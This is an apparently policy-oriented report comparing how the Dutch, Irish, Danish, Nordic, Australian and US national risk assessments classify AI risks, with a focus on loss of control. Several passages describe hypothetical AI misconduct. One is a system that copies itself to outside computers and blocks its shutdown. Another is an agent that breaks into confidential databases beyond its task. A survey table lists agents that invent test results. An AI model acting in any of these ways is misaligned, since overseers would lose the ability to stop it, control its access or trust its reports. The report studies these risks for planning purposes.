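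HCSS concedes that nobody knows how strongly fear of AI is linked to conspiracy thinking, which weakens the case for silence. It also objects more to publicity than to assessment. Officials could assess loss of control in private, or describe it publicly as soberly as they describe a flood from the sea.

Two core members of the network have since written their own AI scenarios. TNO wrote its scenarios in 2026 as part of a study of AI safety, which also covers the rise of AI safety institutes, a market consultation and existing Dutch initiatives. The scenarios are not part of the national risk diagram because they came four years after the network scored its own.

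The other member, Clingendael, published three scenarios in November 2025 in *Dealing with AI-Augmented Risks to Dutch National Security* (2025). One is about the spread of open-source AI, one about AI agents and one about Europe's growing digital dependence. According to *Scenarios for the next three to five years*, the researchers held a workshop in May 2025 with people from think tanks, the government and the AI sector. Participants considered two major uncertainties, which gave four possible futures. The researchers added a third factor, the availability of open-source models, and then chose the three futures that differed most from the present.

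The scenario about agents, Clingendael's *Plausible Tomorrow 2*, is set in a world where rapid progress has put AI into everything from household devices to robots. The United States and China lead in closed military systems, while the Netherlands has competitive second-tier models. In the story, a Dutch company uses AI to improve car radar. Alphabet, Google's parent company, makes a hostile bid for the Dutch company's technology, and the Dutch government panics and blocks the deal because the technology also has military uses. The conflict is between a government and a company, and the AI does what its makers intended.

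Clingendael wrote the scenarios to help people imagine possible risks, and added an analysis of what each would mean for Dutch and European security. The scenarios are not forecasts, but participants in a workshop, including some from government, considered widespread AI agents worth exploring within three to five years. That is close to the period the network uses for scored scenarios, and much shorter than the one it uses for slow-building threats.

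By 2026 ministers were discussing control over AI more openly. In April, state secretary Aerdts answered questions about autonomous AI assistants, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (2026). Aerdts shared experts' concerns and, drawing on an earlier TNO forecast, gave the example of users losing control over what their assistants do. An assistant with access to many apps could expose private data or let an attacker take over accounts, and it might be unclear who is responsible. Aerdts advised people to be very cautious with experimental assistants such as OpenClaw and not to use them on systems that hold confidential data.

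This is loss of control on a small scale, since a person who loses track of an assistant can usually still disconnect it. The Tweede Kamer record does not link the problem to the national risk analysis. The state secretary relied mainly on regulation. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, people must be able to monitor and stop high-risk systems, including those used as safety components in critical infrastructure.

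The foreign ministry went a little further in June. Its *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026) lists AI-driven cyber attacks, disinformation, and systems that behave unpredictably and raise questions about human control among the risks of AI. According to the strategy, AI tools let attackers with limited means operate on a large scale and make their operations harder to detect. It gives no scenario or score for any of these risks.

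According to the same document, the 2022 analysis and the security strategy based on it, which runs to 2029, "remain" the government-wide framework. The network had produced broad analyses in 2016, 2019 and 2022, so the current one had already been in use longer than either predecessor. The government thus recognised unpredictable AI systems as a security problem in 2026 while using a risk framework that mentions AI only in connection with cyber attacks.

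### Which category would suit loss of control?

Loss of control could fit either unscored category, depending on how it happens. In one hypothetical case, a government spends 15 years handing decisions about benefits, hospital planning and the power grid to AI systems. The staff who knew how to do the work retire, and by the time the systems start making choices that ministers reject, nobody can switch them off without stopping payments and cutting off electricity. In a second hypothetical case, an AI system copies itself to outside computers over a weekend and prevents its operators from shutting it down.

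The first case closely matches the definition of a slow-building threat. Each step is small, the immediate harm is slight, and officials may recognise the tipping point only after they have passed it. The case also matches the agencies' concern about people leaving important decisions to AI. This process had barely begun in the Dutch government by 2025. A survey of public bodies that year found clear overall growth in generative AI, but no sign yet of frequent use of more autonomous assistants.

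The tipping point also resembles some definitions of loss of control. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that existing definitions vary widely. Some require only that people lose reliable direction or oversight, which includes failures of current systems, while others require that there is no clear path to regaining control. The Dutch wording falls between these, since a problem that is "very hard" to counter may still be solvable.

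Apollo's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works. It places scenarios on two scales: severity, or how many people a scenario affects and how badly, and persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The network's definition of a slow-building threat includes something like persistence, but no way to measure it. A persistence scale could help analysts distinguish a system that would take a week to replace from one that a country could not replace at all.

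The second case, a system that escapes over a weekend, fits poorly as a slow-building threat because it would not need 10 to 20 years and its effects could be large at once. It is closer to a wild card, because people can describe it but few can picture it in detail, and its consequences are uncertain but potentially severe. The agencies used similar language in 2024: controversial, very unlikely and not entirely excluded.

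However, whether an event counts as a wild card depends on how easily analysts can imagine it, and that can change quickly. The incidents of summer 2026 made it easier to imagine an AI agent escaping from its test environment. The network's likelihood scale also has a lowest class for scenarios that experts do not consider imaginable, so the same event could in principle be a wild card or a very unlikely scored scenario. The published definitions give no exact boundary between the two.

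Dutch analysts could use both categories, because they do not have to put a whole subject in one place. They already treat cyber threats as scored events and AI-based attacks as a slow-building threat within the same chapter. A gradual loss of control and a sudden escape would also need different descriptions, and probably different preparations.

### How the Dutch categories compare with the British chronic label

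A slow-building threat resembles a British chronic risk, but the British label also covers problems that are already doing serious harm.

| | Slow-building threat (Netherlands) | Wild card (Netherlands) | Chronic risk (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at present | Little | None until the event happens | Often considerable |
| Period | 10 to 20 years | None specified | Medium to long term |
| Tipping point | Often | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |
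| Likelihood and impact scores | No | No | No |
| Form of loss of control that fits best | Gradual dependence on AI | Sudden escape by an AI system | Gradual dependence on AI |

AI-enabled fraud shows the difference. Criminals already commit it, so it fits the British label well but is a poor example of a threat with little immediate impact. By contrast, both countries leave antimicrobial resistance unscored. The Dutch analysts call it a slow-building threat and wrote no scenario for it.

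The two countries' reasons for leaving out scores are also similar, and they are stronger for a gradual change than for a specific event that could happen within five years.

Britain lists AI as a chronic risk, which means the government expects a long-term problem, but the label does not indicate whether that problem might become irreversible. The Dutch tipping point is useful because it gives analysts a reason to consider irreversibility for every slow-building threat, although in 2022 they did not say whether AI might become irreversible.

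Wild cards have no direct equivalent in the British system, where the reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out highly unlikely extremes. Dutch analysts can use a wild card to describe such an extreme, for example an AI system escaping human control, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

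## AI as an amplifier or as a risk of its own: other published assessments

In September 2024 Ireland published a list of national risks with an entry named after AI. Denmark's register, published seven months later, has no such entry but describes how AI helps hackers write phishing emails and hostile states produce fake videos. The two differ less than their entry titles suggest, because an entry named after AI can still be largely about people who misuse it. It is better to compare registers by the role officials give AI: a tool of attackers, an amplifier of other risks, or a risk in its own right.

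### If everyone meant well

One question sorts most cases: would the entry still exist if every human involved meant well?

When attackers use AI as a tool, the harm would not occur without them. For example, an AI system writes to a pensioner asking for bank details only because a fraudster has it do so.

AI can worsen a risk already on the list when an attacker uses it as a tool, but it can also do so without an attacker. Suppose a health service relies on an AI system to forecast how many hospital beds it will need, and the system badly underestimates a winter epidemic. The epidemic would have been an emergency anyway, so officials could cover the faulty forecast in their entry on epidemics.

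AI is a risk in its own right when it can cause harm without making another emergency worse. The harm can be acute, for example if an AI system that dispatches ambulances started sending them to the wrong addresses. It can also be chronic, as when firms automate office work for sound commercial reasons and thousands of clerks cannot find new jobs.

The question is about malice rather than carelessness. An official who pastes confidential records into an unapproved chatbot usually means well. The question also works better on single harms than on whole entries, because one entry on AI may cover both forged videos and job losses.

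### Ireland's entry on AI

Ireland has two risk assessments with the same name. The OECD's *Country case study* of Ireland, part of its work on how governments manage emerging risks, describes how they differ. The Department of the Taoiseach, the prime minister's office, writes a broad overview of strategic risks almost every year, while the Department of Defence assesses possible emergencies every three years. The entry named after AI is in the strategic overview.

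The Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* lists 24 risks over the short, medium and long term, in five groups. "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" is one of five technological risks. The others are energy security, digital exclusion, cybersecurity and data, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Because AI is listed separately from cybersecurity, the entry can cover harms that do not involve hacking, but AI still shares it with other technologies.

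Irish officials already discussed AI at some length in the Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2023* (2023), although the name for this risk was new in 2024. The nearest heading in the 2023 edition was "Disruptive technology". Officials warned of a significant threat to Irish jobs, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI poses significant threat to Irish jobs, says report*. They also expected that AI could generate disinformation, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and conspiracy theories, which might distort markets, undermine social cohesion or cause political instability. Hot Press' *National Risk Assessment report outlines challenges facing Ireland* (2023) adds that officials saw opportunities in the same advances.

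Only some of these harms depend on bad intentions. The threat to jobs does not, since an employer can buy software to save money without wishing anyone harm. Most of the disinformation comes from people who want to deceive. Market distortion could happen with or without bad intentions. A criminal might use a faked announcement to move a share price, but honest investment firms could also cause a crash if they all relied on similar AI models and sold at the same moment. In 2023, Irish officials therefore described AI as both a risk in its own right and a tool for attackers, a year before they put AI in the heading.

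Irish officials move subjects between risk groups quite freely, so readers can infer little from the word "technological". For example, officials classed digital exclusion as a societal risk in 2023 and a technological one in 2024. They also moved pandemics and antimicrobial resistance from the environmental group to the societal one.

The way officials compile Ireland's overview makes it fairly easy to include a subject like AI. Nobody has to write a scenario for a proposed risk or estimate how many people it might kill. A steering group from all departments drafts a list, reviews the literature and then asks the public what is missing. In 2024 the consultation ran from 22 April to 17 May, and anyone could answer a survey or send an email. Ireland introduced the exercise after the financial crisis of 2008–09, partly to guard against groupthink. The OECD likens the result to the World Economic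 Forum's annual Global Risks Report.

The low bar also limits what readers can learn from the entry. Officials list all the risks without ranking them, so readers cannot tell whether they worry more about AI than about housing. They name no owner for any risk and deliberately make no recommendations. The UK's chronic-risk entry on AI is also unscored, but it gives examples of mitigations.

The Irish entry is also getting old. The government published no overview in 2025, the first gap since 2014 apart from the Covid-19 pandemic, according to The Irish Times' *Government has not published risk assessment since 2024 despite rising global tensions* (2026). In March 2026 the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, replied to a parliamentary question that the 2024 edition "remains valid today" and that his department hoped to produce the next one later in the year. A similar reply in 2025 had indicated that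 a new edition would appear that year.

Roderic O'Gorman, the Green Party leader who asked the question, said it was hard to understand how the government could neglect the exercise at such a time. He was thinking of war and energy prices, but the argument applies at least as well to AI, because the public could last comment on the list in May 2024, and Irish public bodies have since begun to consider AI systems that act with little supervision.

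### Ireland's scored emergencies

The Department of Defence's latest assessment, the National Risk Assessment for Ireland 2023, covers 22 civil, natural, transportation and technological risks that could trigger a national emergency. *Tánaiste publishes results of National Risk Assessment 2023*, a Government of Ireland press release of 28 March 2024, lists a pandemic, a cyber attack and a disruption to a critical supply chain as the highest rated. The OECD also includes an infection resistant to antimicrobial drugs in the top group. None of these four risks is an AI event, though AI could help someone carry out a cyber attack.

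Departments and agencies first submit risks that might cause a national emergency. A working group then removes high-impact, low-probability risks and those below the threshold for a key national risk, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Groups of experts decide on a reasonable worst-case scenario for each remaining risk, as British planners do, and rate its likelihood and impact. They also record their confidence, based on the quality and quantity of the data.

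An AI scenario could go unscored in this process in two ways. If the working group thought a catastrophic failure too improbable, it would remove the scenario before the experts met. Officials might instead label the risk "emerging", meaning that it has not reached "a level of maturity" at which the method can handle it. The Government of Ireland does not name the emerging risks in its press release.

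The OECD finds a weakness in the second label, "emerging". Irish officials define emerging risks as ones likely to appear in the medium to long term, but a new risk can also arrive very quickly. The OECD warns that officials who think it too early to assess such a risk may miss one that develops within days. The warning is about emerging risks in general, but it applies well to AI, because a company can release a model to millions of users in an afternoon, along with any faults that nobody noticed in testing.

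Each group of experts considered emerging risks within its own specialist area, so they could all overlook a risk that cuts across several areas. For example, hospitals, banks and ports might all come to depend on the same AI system. Health experts would consider the risk to patients, and transport experts the risk to ships, but neither group would necessarily consider what happens if the system fails everywhere at once.

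Officials have a process for moving a risk from the unscored list to the scored one. At each meeting of the Government Task Force on Emergency Planning, the lead department reports whether an emerging risk should be removed, should stay under observation or is ready for formal assessment. One official told the OECD that the centre of government cannot see how departments forecast or how much expertise they have. The OECD also found no evidence of exercises for emerging risks, and an official asked, "How do you exercise an emerging risk?"

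Ireland might do well to write a specific scenario for AI, as its planners have done for antimicrobial resistance. The strategic overview lists resistance as a long-term subject, while the emergency assessment scores an infection that resists treatment. Britain and the Netherlands have no such scored event. For AI, Ireland could keep the broad entry and add one AI failure to the emergency assessment, with a cause, a duration and a number of people affected.

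For now, the response to an AI emergency would probably rely on general arrangements. Ireland's emergency framework identifies 50 types of emergency and assigns each to one of eight lead departments. Those departments need a specific plan for each of their risks and a generic plan for any other crisis.

### AI as a "systemic risk" in Irish public services

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assesses cyber risks separately. Its *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025) gives an overview of systemic cyber threats to the state, its critical infrastructure and their supply chains. According to the NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), the 2025 assessment identified AI as "a systemic risk". British officials also describe chronic risks as "systemic" when they explain why they don't score them.

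The 2026 document is more concrete because the NCSC wrote it for people who run public sector computer systems. It assesses the cyber security risks of deploying AI in public bodies. Although it is not a national register, it covers some harms that the accounts of AI as a hacker's aid leave out.

Much of it still concerns attackers. Criminals, activists and state-backed groups may try to steal training data, manipulate a model with malicious inputs or gain access through a careless supplier. In these cases AI is more the target than the tool. These risks, too, would all disappear if everyone had good intentions.

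Other passages describe failures that need no attacker. An AI system's behaviour can change after deployment as developers update the model and it processes new data. If the system misreads data, it can make wrong decisions, which may lead to inconsistent services or even the withdrawal of essential ones "during critical times". Such a failure would be a risk in its own right in a quiet week, but an amplifier during a flood, when people need emergency payments and shelter.

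The NCSC pays particular attention to AI agents, which it calls an emerging area of risk. Agents often hold elevated credentials, which let them open databases and change records that ordinary users cannot. The NCSC is mainly concerned that someone could misuse or compromise an agent, which could then take unauthorised actions, extract data and cause widespread disruption.

The centre also surveyed public bodies. Most planned to expand their use of AI over the following twelve months, and a significant number were considering using agents soon. Few had monitoring designed for AI. Staff were also using AI tools outside their organisations' control. The centre counts this use as a possible insider threat even when they mean no harm.

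The survey makes it harder to treat AI in Ireland as a medium- to long-term risk. If public bodies are considering using AI agents within a year or so, a scenario in which an agent fails would fit easily within the emergency assessment's three-year cycle.

### Denmark's hackers and fake videos

*Nationalt Risikobillede 2025* ("national risk picture") is the fourth edition of a register that Danish authorities have produced since 2013. Styrelsen for Samfundssikkerhed, the national agency for civil resilience, wrote it mainly for emergency planners, and it covers about the next five years. It came out on 10 April 2025, according to *Styrk kommunens beredskab*, an emergency planning guide from KL, the association of Danish municipalities.

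None of the register's 16 types of event is about AI. They include cyber incidents, energy shortages, infectious diseases, storms, terrorism and events in space. Two further chapters, on security policy and on climate change, describe a "backdrop" that affects many of the events.

Danish officials call climate change a "risikoforstærker" (risk amplifier) because it can make several types of event more frequent or worse. These include storm surges, which flood harbours regardless of anyone's intent. AI does not get a backdrop chapter, and in the summary the agency says only that it expects AI, along with IT outsourcing and quantum computers, to "påvirke risikoen" (affect the risk) of cyber incidents.

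In its chapter on cyber incidents, the agency notes that hackers can already use AI to write convincing phishing emails, produce parts of malicious code and gather information about possible victims. It thinks this could make a successful attack more likely, and it expects AI to play a larger part in future incidents.

The agency also discusses AI in its passage on hybrid methods, which are hostile acts by foreign states that fall short of conventional military force. It writes that AI, especially generative AI, could increase the threat from disinformation because it gives hostile actors cheap, simple tools for making realistic text, images, video and sound. The agency adds that such material has become easier to spread widely, for example through "troll farms" that post large amounts of it on social media.

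Both passages treat AI as a tool of attackers. The Danish text on outsourcing, by contrast, also covers accidents. Many authorities and companies have handed their IT to a few large suppliers, so a technical fault or an attack at one of them could affect a great many organisations at once. The same reasoning would apply to a few dominant AI suppliers, but the agency's paragraph on AI is about hackers.

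Disinformation is slightly harder to classify than hacking. The agency distinguishes it from misinformation, which people spread without knowing that it is false, and warns that misinformation can also have serious consequences. Someone who shares a fake video of a minister may want to warn the neighbours. A chatbot could even invent an evacuation order that well-meaning people then pass on, without anyone intending to deceive. However, the Danish passage on AI starts with hostile actors, and most of the danger it describes would not exist without them.

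#### Scenarios and ratings

The agency includes a fictional scenario that begins "Hvad nu hvis…" (What if…) for each type of event and for hybrid methods. In the hybrid scenario, Russia attacks a Baltic country by hybrid means and tries to stop western European members of NATO from helping. Cyber attacks knock out control systems at waterworks that supply some of Denmark's largest cities, and the water supply is unreliable for days. Arsonists strike companies that supply the defence industry. Social media fills with fake videos of political leaders blaming NATO, and official announcements get lost among them.

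Deepfakes make this emergency worse, but the planners' main problems are still water, fires and public confusion. AI plays no part in the cyber incident scenario, in which ransomware locks thousands of computers at Danish pharmaceutical companies. Most of the companies need two weeks to restore much of their data and resume work. Hospitals would be short of the same medicines whether a person or an AI system had written the malicious code, so a planner could reasonably leave AI out.

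The Danish ratings cannot show how much AI adds to a risk, because the agency rates cyber incidents as a whole and AI is one of several influences on them. The agency rates each type of event on ten parameters. Four describe what makes the event hard to deal with: its duration, geographical spread, frequency and lack of warning. The other six are consequences for life, health, the environment, the economy, property and essential services. The method is mainly qualitative and has no fixed thresholds, because its purpose is to compare the events with one another.

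#### How the Danish register could come to include AI

Two changes that the agency made in 2025 suggest how a Danish entry on AI might come about. First, it renamed the 2022 chapters on nuclear and maritime "accidents" so that they now cover "incidents", because the threat of sabotage has grown. A single chapter can therefore cover both deliberate acts and mishaps, whereas British officials assess malicious and non-malicious risks by different methods. The Danish approach has a practical advantage for AI. The agency points out that sabotage can look like an accident, and in the first hours of an AI failure, engineers may not know whether the cause is an intruder, a fault or a system pursuing the wrong aim.

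The second change concerns energy shortages, which the agency treated in earlier editions as a consequence of other events, such as a storm that brings down power lines. In 2025 it gave them their own chapter, which also covers problems that start within the energy sector. The agency now treats AI rather as it used to treat energy shortages, as part of its account of other events. Officials could take the same step for AI by adding incidents that begin inside an AI system.

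### Finland, Norway and Estonia: what the rules let in

In some countries, the scope of the assessment settles much of the matter before anyone writes a word about AI.

The *National risk assessment 2023* of Finland's Ministry of the Interior covers "relatively sudden incidents" that force the authorities to depart from their normal work or even ask other countries for help. This could include an AI failure that stopped payments overnight, but not a gradual loss of office jobs, however serious. The assessment came out on 14 February 2023, less than three months after the launch of ChatGPT, which left little time to take account of generative AI. Finland has since begun work on an update.

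Finland's classification of causes leaves more room to treat AI as a risk of its own. In *Threats targeting the vital functions of society*, Finland's Security Committee lists technological developments as a source of threats alongside human action and natural causes. An official using those headings can classify an AI risk without identifying a malicious person behind it. But a technological development may only give people a better weapon, so the heading alone doesn't make AI a risk in its own right.

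The 2026 risk assessment from Norway's national security authority has a narrower scope and deals almost entirely with deliberate harm (NSM, 2026). It explains how authorities and businesses should protect themselves against the threats that the country's intelligence and security services describe each year, and recommends measures against espionage, sabotage, terrorism and "sammensatte trusler" (literally "compound threats", meaning hybrid ones). AI fits within this scope as a tool for spies and saboteurs or as a weakness they can exploit, but an ambulance system that fails without being attacked would fall outside it.

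Estonia's national risk assessment has four parts, according to the Government Office: the general environment and emerging risks, threat assessments, sector analyses and municipal analyses. The office writes the first part from opinion surveys, strategic documents and other public sources, while the responsible authorities analyse the risks in their own areas. Officials could describe the spread of AI as a trend in the first part and leave a faulty AI system in a power station to the energy sector's analysis. As in Ireland, a new risk might remain listed only as a trend for a long time if no authority considered it part of its area.

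### Method, date or judgement?

Publication date explains little of the difference between Ireland and Denmark, because the Danish register is newer but gives AI a smaller role. However, timing probably explains why Irish officials replaced the heading "Disruptive technology" with one that names AI, since they made the change during a period of rapid progress and public interest in AI. Timing may also matter for Finland.

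Differences in method explain more, and the best evidence comes from Ireland, whose government published two assessments about six months apart. AI has a named entry in the one that collects subjects for discussion. The other scores emergencies, which requires a scenario that experts can rate for each risk, and it ranks pandemics, cyber attacks and other events with a longer record highest. This emergency assessment and Finland's assessment both follow from a 2013 European Union decision on civil protection, which helps explain why they concentrate on events that emergency services might have to handle.

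Who contributes to an assessment may also affect how it treats AI. For its chapter on security policy, Styrelsen for Samfundssikkerhed draws heavily on the Danish intelligence services, which monitor hostile actors, and the chapter presents AI as something such actors use. NSM also starts from the work of intelligence and security services. The Irish strategic overview involves every government department and the public, and one of its main concerns in 2023 was jobs. The pattern covers only a few countries, but the Dutch intelligence agencies also fit it, since they attributed the threat to how people use AI.

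Stated judgements play a smaller part. The Danish agency gives reasons for the chapters it added in 2025, such as the war in Ukraine, but does not discuss whether AI should have had its own chapter. Irish officials say they left emerging risks unscored because the risks are not mature enough for the method. That judgement is about the evidence and leaves open how bad an AI emergency could be.

| Assessment | Published | Period or scope | Role of AI, or where AI would fit |
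|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, strategic overview | September 2024 | Short, medium and long term | Named entry, shared with other advanced technologies; no risk has a score |
| Ireland, emergency assessment | March 2024 | National emergencies; new edition every three years | No AI event among the top-rated risks; emerging risks have no score |
| Denmark | April 2025 | About five years | Tool of hackers and hostile states; no event type or score of its own |
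| Finland | February 2023 | Relatively sudden incidents | A sudden AI failure could qualify, but gradual harm could not |
| Norway, security authority | 2026 | Espionage, sabotage, terrorism and hybrid threats | Fits best as a tool of attackers or a weak point |
| Estonia | Method only | Trends, threats, sectors and municipalities | Could be an emerging risk or part of a sector's analysis |

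## Countries without a comparable public register: Australia and the United States

Australia and the United States publish a great deal about the dangers they face, but neither publishes one list that rates floods, pandemics, cyber attacks and accidents on a common scale, so readers cannot look up whether officials think AI is a bigger problem than a fuel shortage. Readers can still compare what each official assessment covers, whether it leaves room for unintended harm, and what part AI plays in it. The absence of AI from an assessment means little if the subject is outside its scope, as AI agents would be in a climate assessment.

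### Australia's separate assessments

*AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, states that Australia has no national risk assessment. Arnagretta Hunter, a physician, and Rumtin Sepasspour, a policy researcher, make the same point in The Canberra Times. They write that an earlier Labor government did carry out a national security risk assessment, but that it covered only malicious threats such as terrorism and espionage. Because the government has no agreed list of risks, they argue, security officials, economists, health specialists and emergency managers would each name a risk from their own field as the greatest.

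*Australia's National Climate Risk Assessment* (Australian Climate Service, 2025) is national and public, but it covers only climate risks. The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework applies to many kinds of emergency, presumably including an AI emergency, and the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found it largely appropriate for responding to crises. But its purpose is to organise the response, and a minister could not use it to decide whether an AI failure deserves more preparation than a cyclone.

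Australia also has a suitable method in the *National emergency risk assessment guidelines*, which take an all-hazards approach and can cover risks from technology. An official could use them to assess an AI scenario, but the result would cover only that risk unless someone applied the method to the whole country.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, publishes an annual cyber threat report. In its cyber security strategy for 2023–2030, the government promises to support the safe and responsible use of AI. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the government by Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns on long-term risks, describes the strategy's approach to AI as "watch and wait". It also says that the discussion paper for the strategy's next phase, which looks ahead to 2028, mentions AI only briefly and in general terms.

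### The infrastructure review

Australia's closest equivalent to a national risk register is the *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review* (2025) from the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), part of the Department of Home Affairs. The review covers accidents and natural hazards as well as attacks, but only where they affect critical infrastructure such as energy, water, hospitals and communications.

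CISC sorts the risks into five groups: cyber and information, supply chain, physical, natural hazard and personnel. For each group it plots several risks on a chart of plausibility against damage. Plausibility reflects both the threat and how vulnerable the infrastructure is to it, and damage reflects the worst-case impact. The ratings are qualitative, so the charts show that one risk is more plausible than another but don't give probabilities or numbers of deaths.

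"AI implementation risk" is one of five cyber risks on the review's charts, but it is not among the top risks listed for either plausibility or damage. Third-party cyber risk, meaning an attack through a supplier, ranks first for plausibility. An extreme cyber incident ranks first for damage, followed by the risk from connecting office networks to industrial equipment.

In the accompanying text, CISC welcomes AI tools that help defenders monitor their networks, but warns that the same tools can strengthen attackers and make connected systems more vulnerable. It expects malicious actors to quickly exploit weaknesses in systems that use AI. Capital Brief's *AI-driven malware poses rising threat to Australia's critical infrastructure* reports that the previous edition also concentrated on hackers, with warnings about adaptable malware and tailored deception. The Department of Home Affairs' *Critical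 Infrastructure Annual Risk Review highlights changing risk landscape* (2025) goes a little further, listing new and more complex risks from "agentic" AI among the developments that infrastructure operators must manage.

An AI agent that caused harm on its own initiative would fit awkwardly into the review's categories. The definition of a cyber hazard includes cases where "a person" misuses information or takes unauthorised control of a computer system, and the definition of a personnel hazard refers to a worker's malice or negligence. These definitions are not exhaustive, and an operator could treat the failure of an AI supplier as a supply chain hazard. Even so, Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (2025) asks the government to clarify or update the rules so that operators' risk programmes cover AI hazards.

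Global Shield Australia, which lobbies for policies to reduce catastrophic risk, also points out that no law requires a regular, forward-looking assessment of risk to Australia's infrastructure. It wants one at least every three years, in classified and public versions. That would bring Australia closer to the British system, though only for infrastructure. Such an assessment would cover a model that escaped from an AI company's laboratory only once it threatened a power station or a bank, unless the government also counted the laboratory as critical infrastructure.

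### Sixty-four experts and five threats

The Strategist analysts had no official rating to cite, so they used their own. They report that experts estimated a 10–20% chance of losing control of an AI system within five years. The figure comes from the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, a survey that Greg Sadler and colleagues at Good Ancestors published on 19 August 2025.

In a survey, 64 people with expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law assessed five threats. They came from universities, law firms and AI labs, according to Australians for AI Safety's press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). For each threat, they judged how likely it was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm could be if it occurred, and whether current government measures were adequate.

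"Moderate" harm begins at about nine deaths or A$20 million in economic costs. "Significant" harm begins at 41 deaths or A$200 million, "severe" at 201 deaths or A$2 billion, and "catastrophic" above 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

| Threat | What it means | Rated at least moderate harm as likely (55% or more) | Expected significant or worse harm if it occurred | Rated current measures inadequate |
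|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An agent pursues the intended goal incompetently, for example by inventing test results | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent competently pursues a goal its user did not intend | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | People remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model helps people carry out cyber attacks or build weapons | 33% | 77% | 84% |
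| Loss of control | A lab loses control of a model that copies itself, repeatedly improves itself or bypasses containment | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The experts considered loss of control the least likely of the five threats, but its median impact rating was the highest, at catastrophic. Their top policy priority was access to dangerous capabilities. They thought it 40–50% likely to cause at least moderate harm, and its median impact rating was severe.

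The second threat in the table is a misaligned system, though the table uses a different term. In Good Ancestors' example, a user asks an agent to gather market research and the agent breaks into confidential databases to get it. Good Ancestors distinguishes this from loss of control, which it defines as a failure at an AI lab. The distinction would be less clear if the agent then prevented its user from stopping it.

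### What the 10–20% covers

The 10–20% figure is the estimated chance that loss of control causes at least moderate harm in Australia, which would include an incident that killed nobody but cost A$20 million. The experts rated the severity of potential harm in a separate question. Someone who expected a fairly small incident but could imagine a disaster might have answered "10–20%" to the first question and "catastrophic" to the second. The survey therefore does not establish a 10–20% chance of more than 1,000 deaths, although the analysts combine the two answers when they compare loss of control with a pandemic in Britain's assessment.

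The impact ratings are also hard to compare with a register's, because The Strategist and the press release both describe deaths or costs per year, while a register normally scores the damage from one event. Forty deaths in one night would be an emergency, but forty deaths a year from scattered failures would be a chronic problem for regulators.

The experts also disagreed widely. Almost a fifth put the probability of harm from loss of control above 50%, far higher than the median estimate. The experts answered before the incidents with AI agents in summer 2026 and might answer differently today. Those incidents involved some of the mechanisms in the survey's definition but did not meet its threshold for harm.

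Good Ancestors wants an Australian AI Act and a national AI safety institute, and people who already work on AI risk may be more worried than other specialists. Their estimates could still be right, but a government would want to repeat the exercise with participants it had chosen itself. It would also need more than a questionnaire. The Strategist presents the research as an application of the British method, but British departments have to defend their scores before an independently chaired panel and can draw on secret intelligence. The analysts have made their method and scenarios available to any agency that wants to use them.

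A larger international survey, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has since produced more alarming figures. It used the Delphi method with 272 experts, who could revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts thought 18 of 24 types of AI risk were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. With practical mitigations, the number of such risks fell to five.

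In that survey, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The threshold for deaths is a thousand times higher than in the Australian survey, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. Both surveys show that experts can give numerical estimates of AI risks when asked.

### The planned US register

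The United States has an official plan for a register. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which President Trump signed in March, gave his national security adviser 240 days, until mid-November, to coordinate development of a National Risk Register. The register is meant to quantify risks and inform intelligence work, federal budgets, and investment by states and companies.

The same order called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out more than a year later and still describes the register as something to implement. It mentions AI as an asset, with promises to build AI faster and to use trustworthy American systems to strengthen the country.

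How the register treats AI could depend on the wording of the order, which covers "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure, its related systems and their users. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid is malign, but a grid failure caused by a faulty AI system is neither natural nor malign. Officials could still interpret the order as covering such failures, since they would be unlikely to want to exclude every industrial accident.

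The other phrase is in the strategy, where officials want to base risk estimates on realistic assessments rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". British planners also exclude highly unlikely extremes. But officials might disagree about whether loss of control is speculative or realistic after the incidents of summer 2026. The strategy gives no probability below which a scenario is too speculative.

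### AI in the 2026 threat assessment

The best-known official survey of dangers to the United States is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released on 18 March 2026. Director of National Intelligence Gabbard (2026) told senators that it represents the intelligence agencies' assessment of threats to US citizens, the homeland and US interests. It has three broad parts, on the homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors", according to *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026).

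AI has a prominent place in the 2026 US Annual Threat Assessment, where the intelligence agencies call it a "defining technology for the 21st century" (The Defense Post, *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*, 2026). Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, notes that this is the first edition with a dedicated section on technological challenges, which also covers quantum computing and semiconductors. The agencies name China as the most capable competitor in AI and write that it aims to displace American leadership by 2030. They also say AI makes adversaries' operations more effective, with consequences for the defence of infrastructure.

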